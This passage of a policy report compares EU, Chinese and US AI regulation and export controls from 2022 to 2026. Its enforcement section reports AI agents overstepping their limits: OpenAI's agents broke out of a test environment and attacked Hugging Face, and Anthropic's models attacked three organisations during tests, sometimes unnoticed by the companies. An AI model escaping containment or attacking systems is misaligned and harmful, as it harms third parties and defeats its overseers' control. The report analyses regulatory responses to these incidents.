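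The Commission has narrower power over the high-risk list. It can add a use only within the eight existing areas, and only if the risk is at least as great as that of the uses already there. Parliament had wanted to let the Commission add whole areas too. Emborg supported that idea as an answer to the pacing problem, though she acknowledged that it would weaken democratic legitimacy, since the Commission would decide without active approval from Parliament or the Council. Their right to object limits that loss. Under the narrower power, the Commission cannot add AI companions, chatbots that people treat as friends or partners, as a high-risk use in their own right. Companionship is not one of the eight areas, so that would require new legislation. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that a forum that advises the Commission discussed companions in November 2026 as a possible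 subject for its work.

The code of practice explains the duties for models in detail. Independent experts drafted it between September 2024 and July 2025, with contributions from companies, academics and campaigners. The Act had set a deadline of 2 May 2025, but the Commission published the code on 10 July, 23 days before the duties began to apply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that refuse must still obey the Act and show by other means that they do.

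Even with the delay, the experts wrote the code in under a quarter of the time the Act took. They were quick partly because the code has limited legal effect. For example, it can explain how a company should test a model for dangerous capabilities, but cannot extend that duty to a developer the Act exempts.

Scheduled reviews are the slowest of the Act's adaptive parts. The Commission must consider every year whether the banned practices and high-risk uses need changing. It must evaluate the eight high-risk areas by August 2028 and report on the Act as a whole by August 2029 and every four years after that. Each review produces a report, which may lead to a proposal that has to go through Parliament and the Council like any other bill. A review can shorten the recognition lag, since officials must look at the subject on a fixed date, but it doesn't shorten the decision lag.

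### The Digital Omnibus

The Act took longer to implement than planned. Bans on eight practices applied from February 2025 and duties for general-purpose AI models from August 2025. Most of the high-risk duties were due on 2 August 2026, but on 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. That law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and removed the August deadline six days before the duties were due.

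For uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, the high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The Commission had proposed starting the duties a set time after the necessary standards were ready, with these two dates as the latest start dates. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates, which are easier to plan for but apply even if the standards are late again.

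The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus's official name, sets out the case for delay. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, for instance, but relies on technical standards to specify how a company can demonstrate this. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the law. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to deliver these standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Many national governments were also late in setting up authorities to supervise the rules and bodies to certify products. Without a delay, a maker of recruitment software would have had to comply from August 2026 with no accepted way to show that it did and, in some countries, no regulator to consult.

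Opponents of the delay worried mainly about the people such systems assess. Someone whom recruitment software wrongly rejects in 2027 will have none of the protections that legislators promised for 2026. The EU's data protection authorities raised concerns about the postponement in a joint opinion of January 2026 and suggested keeping the original date for some duties, such as those on transparency. The delay also rewarded the bodies that had missed their deadlines, but not the companies that had prepared on time. Because the Omnibus passed so late, careful companies had to keep preparing for August anyway.

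A company that puts a high-risk system on the market before the Act's duties begin can generally keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. Postponing the duties by 16 months also extends this exception to products released in that time, some of which may stay in use for years.

The missing standards justified delaying certification, but they were a weaker reason to delay duties that need no technical test, such as keeping records or telling people that a high-risk system helped decide their case. Some of the Commission's guidance was late too. The Commission published a draft template for assessing a system's impact on fundamental rights only in November 2026, three months after the original timetable would have required public bodies to begin those assessments. Postponing fewer duties would have met most of the practical objections.

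### Why the delay passed faster

Parliament and the Council signed the Omnibus on 8 July 2026, 231 days after the Commission proposed it. That is a fifth of the time the original Act took and well under half the average for a non-urgent first reading.

The Omnibus was in part easier than writing a new law, because it changed dates in a law whose definitions, categories and responsible institutions already existed. But it also redefined the safety components that can make a system high-risk, gave the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models) more power over products built on those models, and moved AI in machinery under a separate law. Disagreement over rules for products delayed a deal that the negotiators had expected in late April, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

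The deadline probably mattered more. While Parliament and the Council negotiated the original Act, failure to agree would have left the law unchanged, so a government that disliked a clause could wait. In 2026, any institution could still block the Omnibus, but the high-risk duties would then apply on 2 August without supporting standards, which the Commission and most governments wanted to avoid. Companies also pressed for delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus, asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years. Job applicants and borrowers, who lost protection, were less organised. A comparison of only two laws cannot show how much each factor contributed.

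The same deadline also led to a new ban. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* recounts that in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into the social network X over sexualised images that users had made with its AI tool, Grok. The Commission's Omnibus proposal had no rule on such tools, but Parliament and the Council added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. They signed it about six months after the investigation began, and it took effect on 2 December 2026. This was remarkably fast for a permanent ban passed by ordinary legislation. As with ChatGPT, a bill was already in progress, and this one had to pass by a set date.

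### Enforcement from August 2026

The duties for general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them until 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand documents, test models itself and order corrective measures. The Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and in serious cases can restrict a model's sale in the EU.

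Soares reports that the Office had 145 staff at the end of July, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a similar figure for the unit that evaluates models. AP reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies, but according to Soares, the Commission had only proposed those posts, and they depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Legislators had set the enforcement date in 2024, yet the extra staff had to wait for that later budget. The Omnibus calls for the Commission to give the Office "adequate" resources but doesn't specify a number.

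The new powers took effect three weeks after a serious incident. From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to the company's incident report of August 2026. OpenAI realised only on 20 July that its own agents were responsible. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had attacked three organisations during tests. Commission officials said that both companies had informed them before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission's recognition lag was therefore short, at least in these cases.

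In late August the AI Office used its powers for the first time, sending two sets of binding requests for information. According to Mondaq, one set covered safety, security, testing by outside experts and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The exact date is uncertain, because Mondaq gives 29 August, a Saturday, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, announced the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, apparently a few days earlier. In October she confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026).

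On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies further questions, this time asking how many incidents had happened, which had affected Europe and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. Virkkunen said that the Office had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. A duty to report incidents cannot shorten the recognition lag if the company has not noticed the incident.

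The lags in the table below start from ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 and from the first day of the attack on Hugging Face, 11 July 2026.

| Step | Date | Days from ChatGPT's release | Days from the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision: signature of the Act | 13 June 2024 | 561 | – |
| Binding effect: duties for models apply | 2 August 2025 | 976 | – |
| Commission can enforce the duties | 2 August 2026 | 1,341 | 22 |
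| First use: binding requests for information | 29 August 2026 | 1,368 | 49 |
| Questions about the incidents | 6 November 2026 | 1,437 | 118 |

The implementation lag for ChatGPT was 415 days, measured from the Act's signature to the first day the duties applied, and another year passed before anyone could enforce them. Providers of models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The legislators chose these gaps to give companies time to adapt and the Commission time to build an office. The gaps would have mattered less if the legislators had set the dates when models were improving more slowly.

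For the break-in, 118 days is a better measure of the EU's response than 49. The Commission would probably have sent its first requests in August anyway, since it had just gained the power to send them, and the requests about training data had nothing to do with hacking. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who date the Commission's questions about the incidents to October, which would shorten the lag by at least six days. Either way, the Commission acted within months because the law already existed. It was also lucky, because the law's duties for models would not yet have applied if the attack had happened a year earlier.

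It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated them as the first enforcement test, while Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, noted that lawyers disputed the Act's reach. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. The Commission could reply that providers must manage systemic risk throughout a model's life, so an escape during testing may be evidence of a poor risk assessment. People familiar with the Commission's plans made a similar argument to Bloomberg. The argument is stronger for a model already on sale than for an unreleased one, and Stan reports that the two OpenAI models in the Hugging Face attack included the company's flagship, Sol.

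By 4 December 2026, 146 days after the break-in began, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against either company. Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to do so that month or in January, but a spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. Campaigners have urged it to use fines and removal from the market if necessary, while President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms. If the EU's courts eventually decide that the exemption for research covers such tests, the Commission will have no delegated power to narrow it and would have to propose another law.

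## Chinese and American rules after ChatGPT, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. China's internet regulator could write binding rules under existing laws, and its rules for chatbots took effect 258 days after the release. By comparison, the EU adapted its AI Act to cover ChatGPT and signed it after 561 days. The White House relied first on voluntary promises and then on an executive order, a president's instruction to federal agencies. President Biden signed the order 334 days after ChatGPT's release, and President Trump revoked it 448 days after it was signed. Congress has not passed a law on frontier models. California has, but its law took effect more than three years after ChatGPT's release.

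### China's interim measures

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which polices online content, was already regulating AI when ChatGPT appeared. On 25 November 2022, five days before the release, it and two ministries finalised a rule on "deep synthesis", their term for AI-generated text, images, audio and video. The rule's text covered most of what ChatGPT does, but *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) explains that officials had written it with deepfakes in mind. Its labels could warn viewers that a video was fake but did little about a chatbot's false answers. The rule also did not cover software that runs offline.

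The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023, 132 days after ChatGPT's release, and took comments until 10 May. According to the CAC's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), it adopted the text on 23 May, 13 days after comments closed, and six other agencies agreed to it. All seven issued the measures 48 days later, on 10 July, with effect from 15 August. The deep synthesis rule had taken ten months from draft to final text, and The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* describes the three months taken here as unusually quick.

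The CAC could move this quickly because it was using delegated authority. The measures are a binding regulation, not a law, so China's legislature, the National People's Congress, did not have to vote on them. Article 1 lists four laws as their basis, as translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). These laws cover cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress, and all were in force before ChatGPT existed.

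Officials also already had a registry they could use, created by a 2021 rule on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses what people see in a news or video feed. Companies use the registry to describe how they trained an algorithm and to submit their own assessment of its security. The CAC required providers of generative AI to file with the same registry. CAC staff had also learned from running the registry. When they first met companies to discuss filings, Sheehan reports, they understood so little of the technology that company representatives resorted to metaphors to explain it.

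This groundwork had been slow. The Communist Party's worries about recommendation algorithms date from 2017, when it turned against the news apps of ByteDance, later known for TikTok. The CAC finalised its rule on them more than four years later. The 258 days after ChatGPT were the final part of a much longer effort. Chinese policy analysts had hoped to learn from the EU's AI Act before writing their own rules, but the Act was taking too long.

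### From draft to final text

The April draft required providers to ensure that their training data was accurate and that everything their systems generated was "true and accurate" (translation by Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*). No developer could meet these requirements, because language models learn from huge amounts of internet text and sometimes make things up. A strict regulator could have used these clauses to shut down any chatbot in the country.

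| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Providers must ensure accuracy and diversity | Providers must take effective measures to improve them |
| Generated content | Must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make it more accurate |
| Illegal output | Retrain within three months so that it does not recur | Stop it, remove it, correct the model and report it |
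| Security assessment and filing | All services offered to the public | Services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people |
| Profiling users from what they type | Banned | No specific ban |
| Serious violations that no other law covers | Suspension or termination, and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Suspension |

Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, attribute many of the changes to comments from companies such as Baidu and SenseTime and from research institutes with ties to ministries. The agencies that joined the CAC also included some whose job is to promote industry. The Politburo, the party's leading body, was a third influence. On 28 April 2023, 17 days after the draft, it called for attention to developing general AI as well as to its risks. Officials quoted that instruction when they explained the final measures to reporters,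 according to the Fushun Public Security Bureau's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*. Nobody outside the process can say which of these influences mattered most.

Some of the changes softened the rules less than they appeared to. Inside Privacy's *Key Takeaways from China's Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures* lists a requirement to verify users' real names among the deletions, but the deep synthesis rule already required this. The final text also dropped the draft's small fines, but fines under existing laws still applied. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, for example, a serious violation can cost a company 50 million yuan or 5% of its annual turnover.

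The final text kept the draft's political controls, requiring services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and banning content that incites subversion. Carnegie Endowment (2023) had criticised the draft for vague language that would let regulators impose their will on companies, and for having no rules on the government's own use of AI. The consultation made the rule workable for companies but did little for users who wanted to discuss politics.

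Baidu opened its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to everyone on 31 August, 16 days after the measures took effect. It had been restricted to invited users since March. By 4 September, eleven companies had reportedly completed their filings and received approval, though Sun and Zeng note that some may have filed voluntarily. Companies had been waiting for permission to launch, so an earlier rule also meant an earlier launch.

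### Later Chinese rules

China has continued to add narrow rules as new products appear. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) turned to AI companions, which the 2023 measures had covered only through a general duty to stop children from becoming over-reliant. It published a draft rule on 27 December and took comments until 25 January 2026 (CAC, 2025, *国家互联网信息办公室就《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见*). Five agencies issued the final rule on 10 April, and it took effect on 15 July (Chen, 2026, *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*). The process took 200 days from draft to effect, compared with 126 for the 2023 measures.

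The rule covers services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, but not customer service bots or work assistants. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), companies may not offer children virtual partners or relatives. They must step in when a user appears suicidal, and show users who seem addicted a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. A provider needs a safety assessment before launch and another when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The highest fine specific to the rule is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), a small sum for a large company, but regulators can also shut a service down.

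California enacted a law on companion chatbots in October 2025, before the CAC published its draft, so China's authoritarian government did not outpace a democracy in this case. The California law applied from January 2026. The EU is slower than both because it would need new legislation to classify companions as high-risk.

Because China adds new rules on top of old ones, a Chinese companion app now has to satisfy the rules on algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI as well as the new one. Sheehan found that some companies had made more than five separate filings for a single app. Chinese regulators accept this confusion so that they can keep up with the technology, but small companies, unlike large ones, often cannot afford to employ people for the compliance work.

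China has been no faster than other governments at passing a comprehensive AI law. In June 2023 the State Council, roughly China's cabinet, said it would prepare one. The work stalled, according to Caixin Global's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First Ever AI Clause* (2025), and in October 2025 the legislature instead added one article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the legislature promised only more research on AI legislation. The State Council's plan for 2026 mentions accelerating a comprehensive law, but none of the 14 draft laws the council intended to submit that year was about AI, according to the National Law Review's *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026).

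Chinese officials seem to see this as a problem. In May 2026 a senior party official promised to improve a "fast-response legislative mechanism" for urgent matters, according to Xinhua's *China to refine AI-related legal framework* (2026). On 3 November an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, again said AI legislation was speeding up, and that the government would regularly review rules and change those that no longer fit, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI*. China moved quickly in 2023 because its agencies can act without the legislature, which has not yet moved quickly itself.

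### The White House's promises and executive order

The US government had no agency with comparable powers over AI, so the White House first tried to persuade companies. Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of four AI companies on 4 May 2023. On 21 July, 233 days after ChatGPT's release, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, promised to test their models for dangerous capabilities before release and to protect the models from theft. Eight more signed in September. The White House secured the first promises within eleven weeks of the May meeting because they needed no vote or public consultation. For the same reason, the promises created no new penalty for breaking them.

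Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, went further. Most of it directed federal agencies to write guidance or study a problem by a set date, but one part bound developers. Companies had to report to the Department of Commerce if they were training a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. Biden imposed this requirement under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from industry for national defence. The department had 90 days to begin, and in late January 2024 the White House announced that the department was using the power.

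Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, in a document that cancelled 78 of Biden's actions. He didn't need a vote, because a president can revoke a predecessor's executive orders without one. Companies had been subject to the reporting requirement for about a year.

In September 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed a permanent regulation that would have required regular reports from developers, but it had not finished the rule by January 2025, when Trump took office. Had the rule been final, his administration would normally have had to propose a repeal, take public comments and be ready to defend its reasons in court. Formal rules are slow to issue for much the same reasons that they are slow to repeal, and for this requirement the Biden administration got neither the speed of a quicker method nor the protection of a finished rule.

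### Congress and the fight over state laws

Congress could have written reporting duties into law. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, called China's AI rules a "wake up call to the nation", as Sheehan recounts. He held a series of meetings with experts and executives that autumn and published a policy roadmap in May 2024, but no frontier AI law followed. Bills are especially easy to block in the Senate, where they usually need the support of 60 of the 100 senators to reach a final vote. Members also disagreed about whether frontier AI needed new rules.

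From 2025 the White House and Republican leaders in Congress put more effort into stopping states from regulating AI. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Common Dreams (2025) reported that Republican leaders tried again in November through the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The final bill left the ban out.

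Supporters of a ban on state AI laws argue that companies cannot follow fifty different sets of rules, and that small companies would suffer most. Public Citizen, a consumer group, replied that the proposal would remove people's existing protections without replacing them with federal ones. The critics' argument was stronger, because a ban in July 2025 would have blocked California's frontier AI law before it was enacted, with no federal law in its place. The supporters' argument would be more persuasive if the ban came with a national standard.

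On 11 December 2025 Trump issued another executive order, telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and tying some federal broadband money to states' AI policies. But only Congress or a court can override a state law, and California's law took effect three weeks later.

In a legislative framework published in March 2026, the White House asked Congress to set a national policy and override state AI laws that the administration considered too burdensome, while keeping some state powers, such as those to protect children. The framework is not binding, and it was still only a request when the AI agent break-ins that July gave Washington a more urgent reason to act.

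### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. It would also have let the state sue a developer whose model caused serious harm. The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

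Newsom objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, though smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it took no account of whether a model was used in risky settings. Wiener had deliberately limited the bill to expensive models to spare start-ups and universities. It is hard to satisfy both concerns, because a law that also covered small models would burden those groups.

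The same month, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. They published a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in March 2025, gathered comments and finished it in June. They took no position on any bill, but recommended more transparency, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harm. Wiener drew on their work in a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

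SB 53 requires much less than SB 1047. Large developers must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, including risks from using a model inside the company. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The state can fine large developers up to $1 million per violation. The law does not require developers to hire auditors or build in a way to shut a model down.

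SB 1047 would have taken effect on 1 January 2025. The veto delayed regulation by a year, and the law California later passed left out most of the bill's stricter duties, including audits. That law drew on published advice, and at least one major developer, Anthropic, publicly supported it. Whether the later law was the better outcome depends on how much the audits would have found, which nobody can now know.

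### How a $100 million threshold ages

SB 1047 would have applied to a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operations threshold, but the $100 million threshold would have risen only with inflation.

The Chinese company DeepSeek showed how such a figure can become outdated. In December 2024, three months after the veto, it released V3, a model that performed about as well as leading American models of that year on many tests. Its technical report gives a training cost of $5.6 million, based on 2.788 million hours of chip time at an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. The total is about an eighteenth of California's threshold.

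The $5.6 million covers only the final training run, though many people took it to be the full cost of creating the model. DeepSeek explicitly left out its earlier research and experiments, and staff and chip purchases would add far more. The figure is still roughly the right one for the legal test in SB 1047, because the bill also counted the cost of the computing used to train a model, not the cost of running the laboratory. V3 would also have been far below the bill's operations threshold, at roughly 3 × 10^24 operations.

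The threshold may still have been right when Wiener wrote it, since he wanted to cover models more powerful than those on sale in 2024, and V3 was not one of them. But the cost of reaching a given level of ability keeps falling. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to match a given language model halves about every eight months. At that rate, and with computing prices unchanged, a developer could match a $100 million model of September 2024 for $12.5 million two years later. The new model would be just as dangerous, but the law would not apply to its developer.

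Companies spend more on training every year, so the $100 million figure, like the EU's threshold, could come to cover unremarkable models.

Bommasani and colleagues advised legislators to make thresholds adaptable and to be ready to replace the measure as well as the number. SB 53 follows only part of this advice. It dropped the $100 million threshold and reserved its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but it still defines a frontier model by 10^26 operations. Starting in 2027, a state department must recommend updates every year, though the legislature can ignore them. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold unless Parliament or the Council objects. Biden's order also let the Department of Commerce change its threshold, but the order ended before that power made a difference.

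China may be about to repeat the mistake. In October 2026 it proposed restricting exports of certain AI models with at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Alibaba had announced plans a month earlier for models with 5 to 10 trillion. But the proposal would also cover models that rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance. A ranking stays current without anyone amending the rule, although officials would have to decide whose ranking to use.

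### New York, Illinois and California again

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with the same $100 million threshold as SB 1047, six months after DeepSeek published its costs. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that the legislature amend it. The amended law, which she signed in March 2026, uses California's revenue test instead. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

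New York signed the first version of its frontier AI law less than three months after California signed SB 53, and matching California's definitions made the law easier to agree on. Bommasani and colleagues had urged states to harmonise their laws so that developers would not face conflicting duties. Illinois took up frontier AI in SB 315, and California followed SB 53 with more AI laws in September 2026. Copying another state's definitions can help states act faster and weaken the case for a federal ban on state AI laws, but it also spreads any numerical threshold that will soon be out of date.

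### What speed bought

The table below measures each response from ChatGPT's release.

| Response | Decision | Binding effect | First use | Days to binding effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's interim measures | 10 July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | 31 August 2023 | 258 |
| White House commitments | 21 July 2023 | Never | – | – |
| Executive Order 14110 | 30 October 2023 | Late January 2024 | Early 2024 | About 425 |
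| California's SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | By January 2026, companies' published plans | 1,128 |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | Not yet | 1,493 |

The figures for the states overstate how long their legislatures take. California began work on a frontier AI bill 14 months after ChatGPT's release and signed one about 20 months later. Those 20 months, which include the veto, are close to the EU's average for an ordinary law.

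Executive agencies produced the fastest binding rules in both countries, but only China's have lasted. The CAC's measures are based on four laws, and the same party still governs, so no one with the power to repeal them has wanted to. Biden's reporting requirement was also based on a law, but his successor opposed it. Executive rules are therefore most likely to be repealed where elections regularly change the government. A new governor could not repeal California's SB 53 without the legislature, but Congress could still override it.

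The type of government only partly predicts how much public scrutiny a rule receives. The CAC published its draft measures for comment and then changed them substantially, while the White House wrote its executive order without asking for comments on a draft. But Chinese critics could not safely challenge the political purpose of the measures, and no independent legislature debated the measures. In California, opponents of SB 1047 could argue against the whole bill in public hearings, and they eventually won.

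China's measures also did not address the danger that most worried California's legislators. They apply to services for the public and exempt companies that develop AI without offering it to anyone, so they would not cover a model that did harm during a laboratory test. SB 53 came more than two years later but covers models that a company uses only internally. Báo Mới reports that in November 2026 China was still planning safety standards that would cover AI from development onwards and address the risk of losing control of it.

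## American export controls on AI chips, 2022 to 2026

On 26 August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release, the US government told Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, that it needed a licence to sell its best products to China, starting immediately. The stated aim was to keep the chips away from military users. The government had much wider powers over the chips used to train AI models than over the companies developing the models, and in 2023 the White House had to rely on a 1950 defence law to get safety test results from those companies.

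Since then, officials have tightened controls overnight several times and loosened some of them within months. But for more than three years, Chinese companies could in practice rent the restricted chips in other countries.

### How export rules avoid the usual delays

US agencies normally have to publish a draft rule and respond to public comments before the final version takes effect. The Export Control Reform Act, which President Trump signed on 13 August 2018, exempts export controls from this procedure. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which is in charge of the controls, cites the exemption when it changes its rules without consultation, as in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). The Act also shields BIS from most of the lawsuits that companies can bring against other agencies over their rules.

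Without the exemption, a comment period would give foreign buyers months to stock up. Even rumours can lead them to do so. In August 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese firms were stockpiling high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, because they expected new limits. BIS restricted the memory on 2 December under rules that took effect that day, three days before their official publication, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

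BIS can act in three main ways. It can write to a single company to say that a product now needs a licence, and the letter binds that company at once. It can issue an interim final rule, which binds everyone from its effective date, and consider comments afterwards. It can also add a foreign company to the Entity List, after which suppliers need a licence to sell that company American goods or technology. Officials from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, decide whom to list. A majority can add a company, but removing one takes a unanimous vote.

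Other agencies take much longer to write rules. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) examined 16 major or otherwise significant rules and found that agencies took about four years on average to complete them, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. The federal workplace safety agency took more than seven years on average to complete the standards it issued between 1981 and 2010, according to GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012).

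GAO measured the time agencies spent developing each rule. BIS does not disclose when it starts drafting, so outsiders can instead measure the time from when a problem is known to when a rule addresses it. By that measure, BIS once revised its chip controls in under a year but took more than three years to deal with rented chips. The exemption removes the comment stage, but officials still have to notice a problem and agree on what to do.

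### Nvidia's redesigned chips

Nvidia had been selling the A100, one of the chips covered by the August 2022 letter, since May 2020. Its rival AMD received a similar letter. BIS issued a general rule on 7 October, 42 days after writing to Nvidia. The rule's limits on chips took effect on 21 October, but the comment period stayed open until December.

The rule restricted chips that had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. BIS calculates the score by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 312 × 16, or 4,992. The speed of data exchange matters when thousands of chips train one model together.

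Because the rule covered only chips that met both tests, Nvidia could avoid it by changing one feature. It kept the A100's processing speed, reduced the data transfer rate from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the modified chip in China as the A800. Nvidia announced the A800 in early November 2022, about a month after the rule. In 2023 it did the same with its next chip, the H100, and called the Chinese version the H800. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

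BIS closed this gap on 17 October 2023, 11 months after the A800 appeared. It dropped the data transfer test and added a lower processing limit for chips that pack a lot of computing into a small area. The revision was due to take effect on 17 November, but on 23 October the government told Nvidia that the new limits applied to its products immediately. BIS tightened its controls on chipmaking equipment at the same time, in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). The agency later had to revise and clarify both rules, which is normal when an agency publishes rules before taking comments.

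Within about three weeks, industry analysts were describing Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20. Its processing score was about 2,370, far below the H100's 15,800, so it was weak for training models. It was still good for running finished models to answer users' questions, because fast memory is especially useful for that and the H20's memory was faster than the H100's.

All of these Nvidia designs were legal. When a threshold is published, engineers know exactly what their company may sell, and a company with a large market to protect can adapt quickly. Nvidia said in 2023 that China and other restricted countries had provided 20% to 25% of its data centre revenue. BIS could have written vaguer rules that were harder to design around, but companies would have struggled to know which sales were legal.

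### Reversals in 2025 and 2026

Restricted chips were also reaching China through other countries. In June 2023, Reuters described a black market for Nvidia's chips. The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule 19 months later, on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office. The rule required licences for advanced chips worldwide. It largely exempted 18 close allies but capped the number of chips that most other countries could buy. Companies had until 15 May to comply.

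On 13 May, two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which the American chip industry and several partner countries had objected to. BIS promised a replacement but did not formally rescind the rule until 19 November 2026, 18 months later. In the meantime, companies could not be sure which parts still applied, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). For example, the rule had codified some of BIS's earlier guidance, and it was unclear whether that guidance still stood.

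The administration also changed its mind about the H20. On 9 April 2025, 17 months after analysts first described the chip, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. On 14 July, 96 days later, Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant the licences, and in August it agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. But Chinese authorities had begun to discourage companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October.

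In December 2025 Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has the same processing score as the H100, more than six times the H20's. BIS wrote the change into its licensing policy in January 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May BIS had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s to China.

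Trade talks with China led to another reversal. In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, to stop listed companies from buying through subsidiaries. The government suspended this rule on 10 November, 41 days after publishing it, as part of a trade truce. The suspension now runs until 10 January 2027.

### Renting restricted chips abroad

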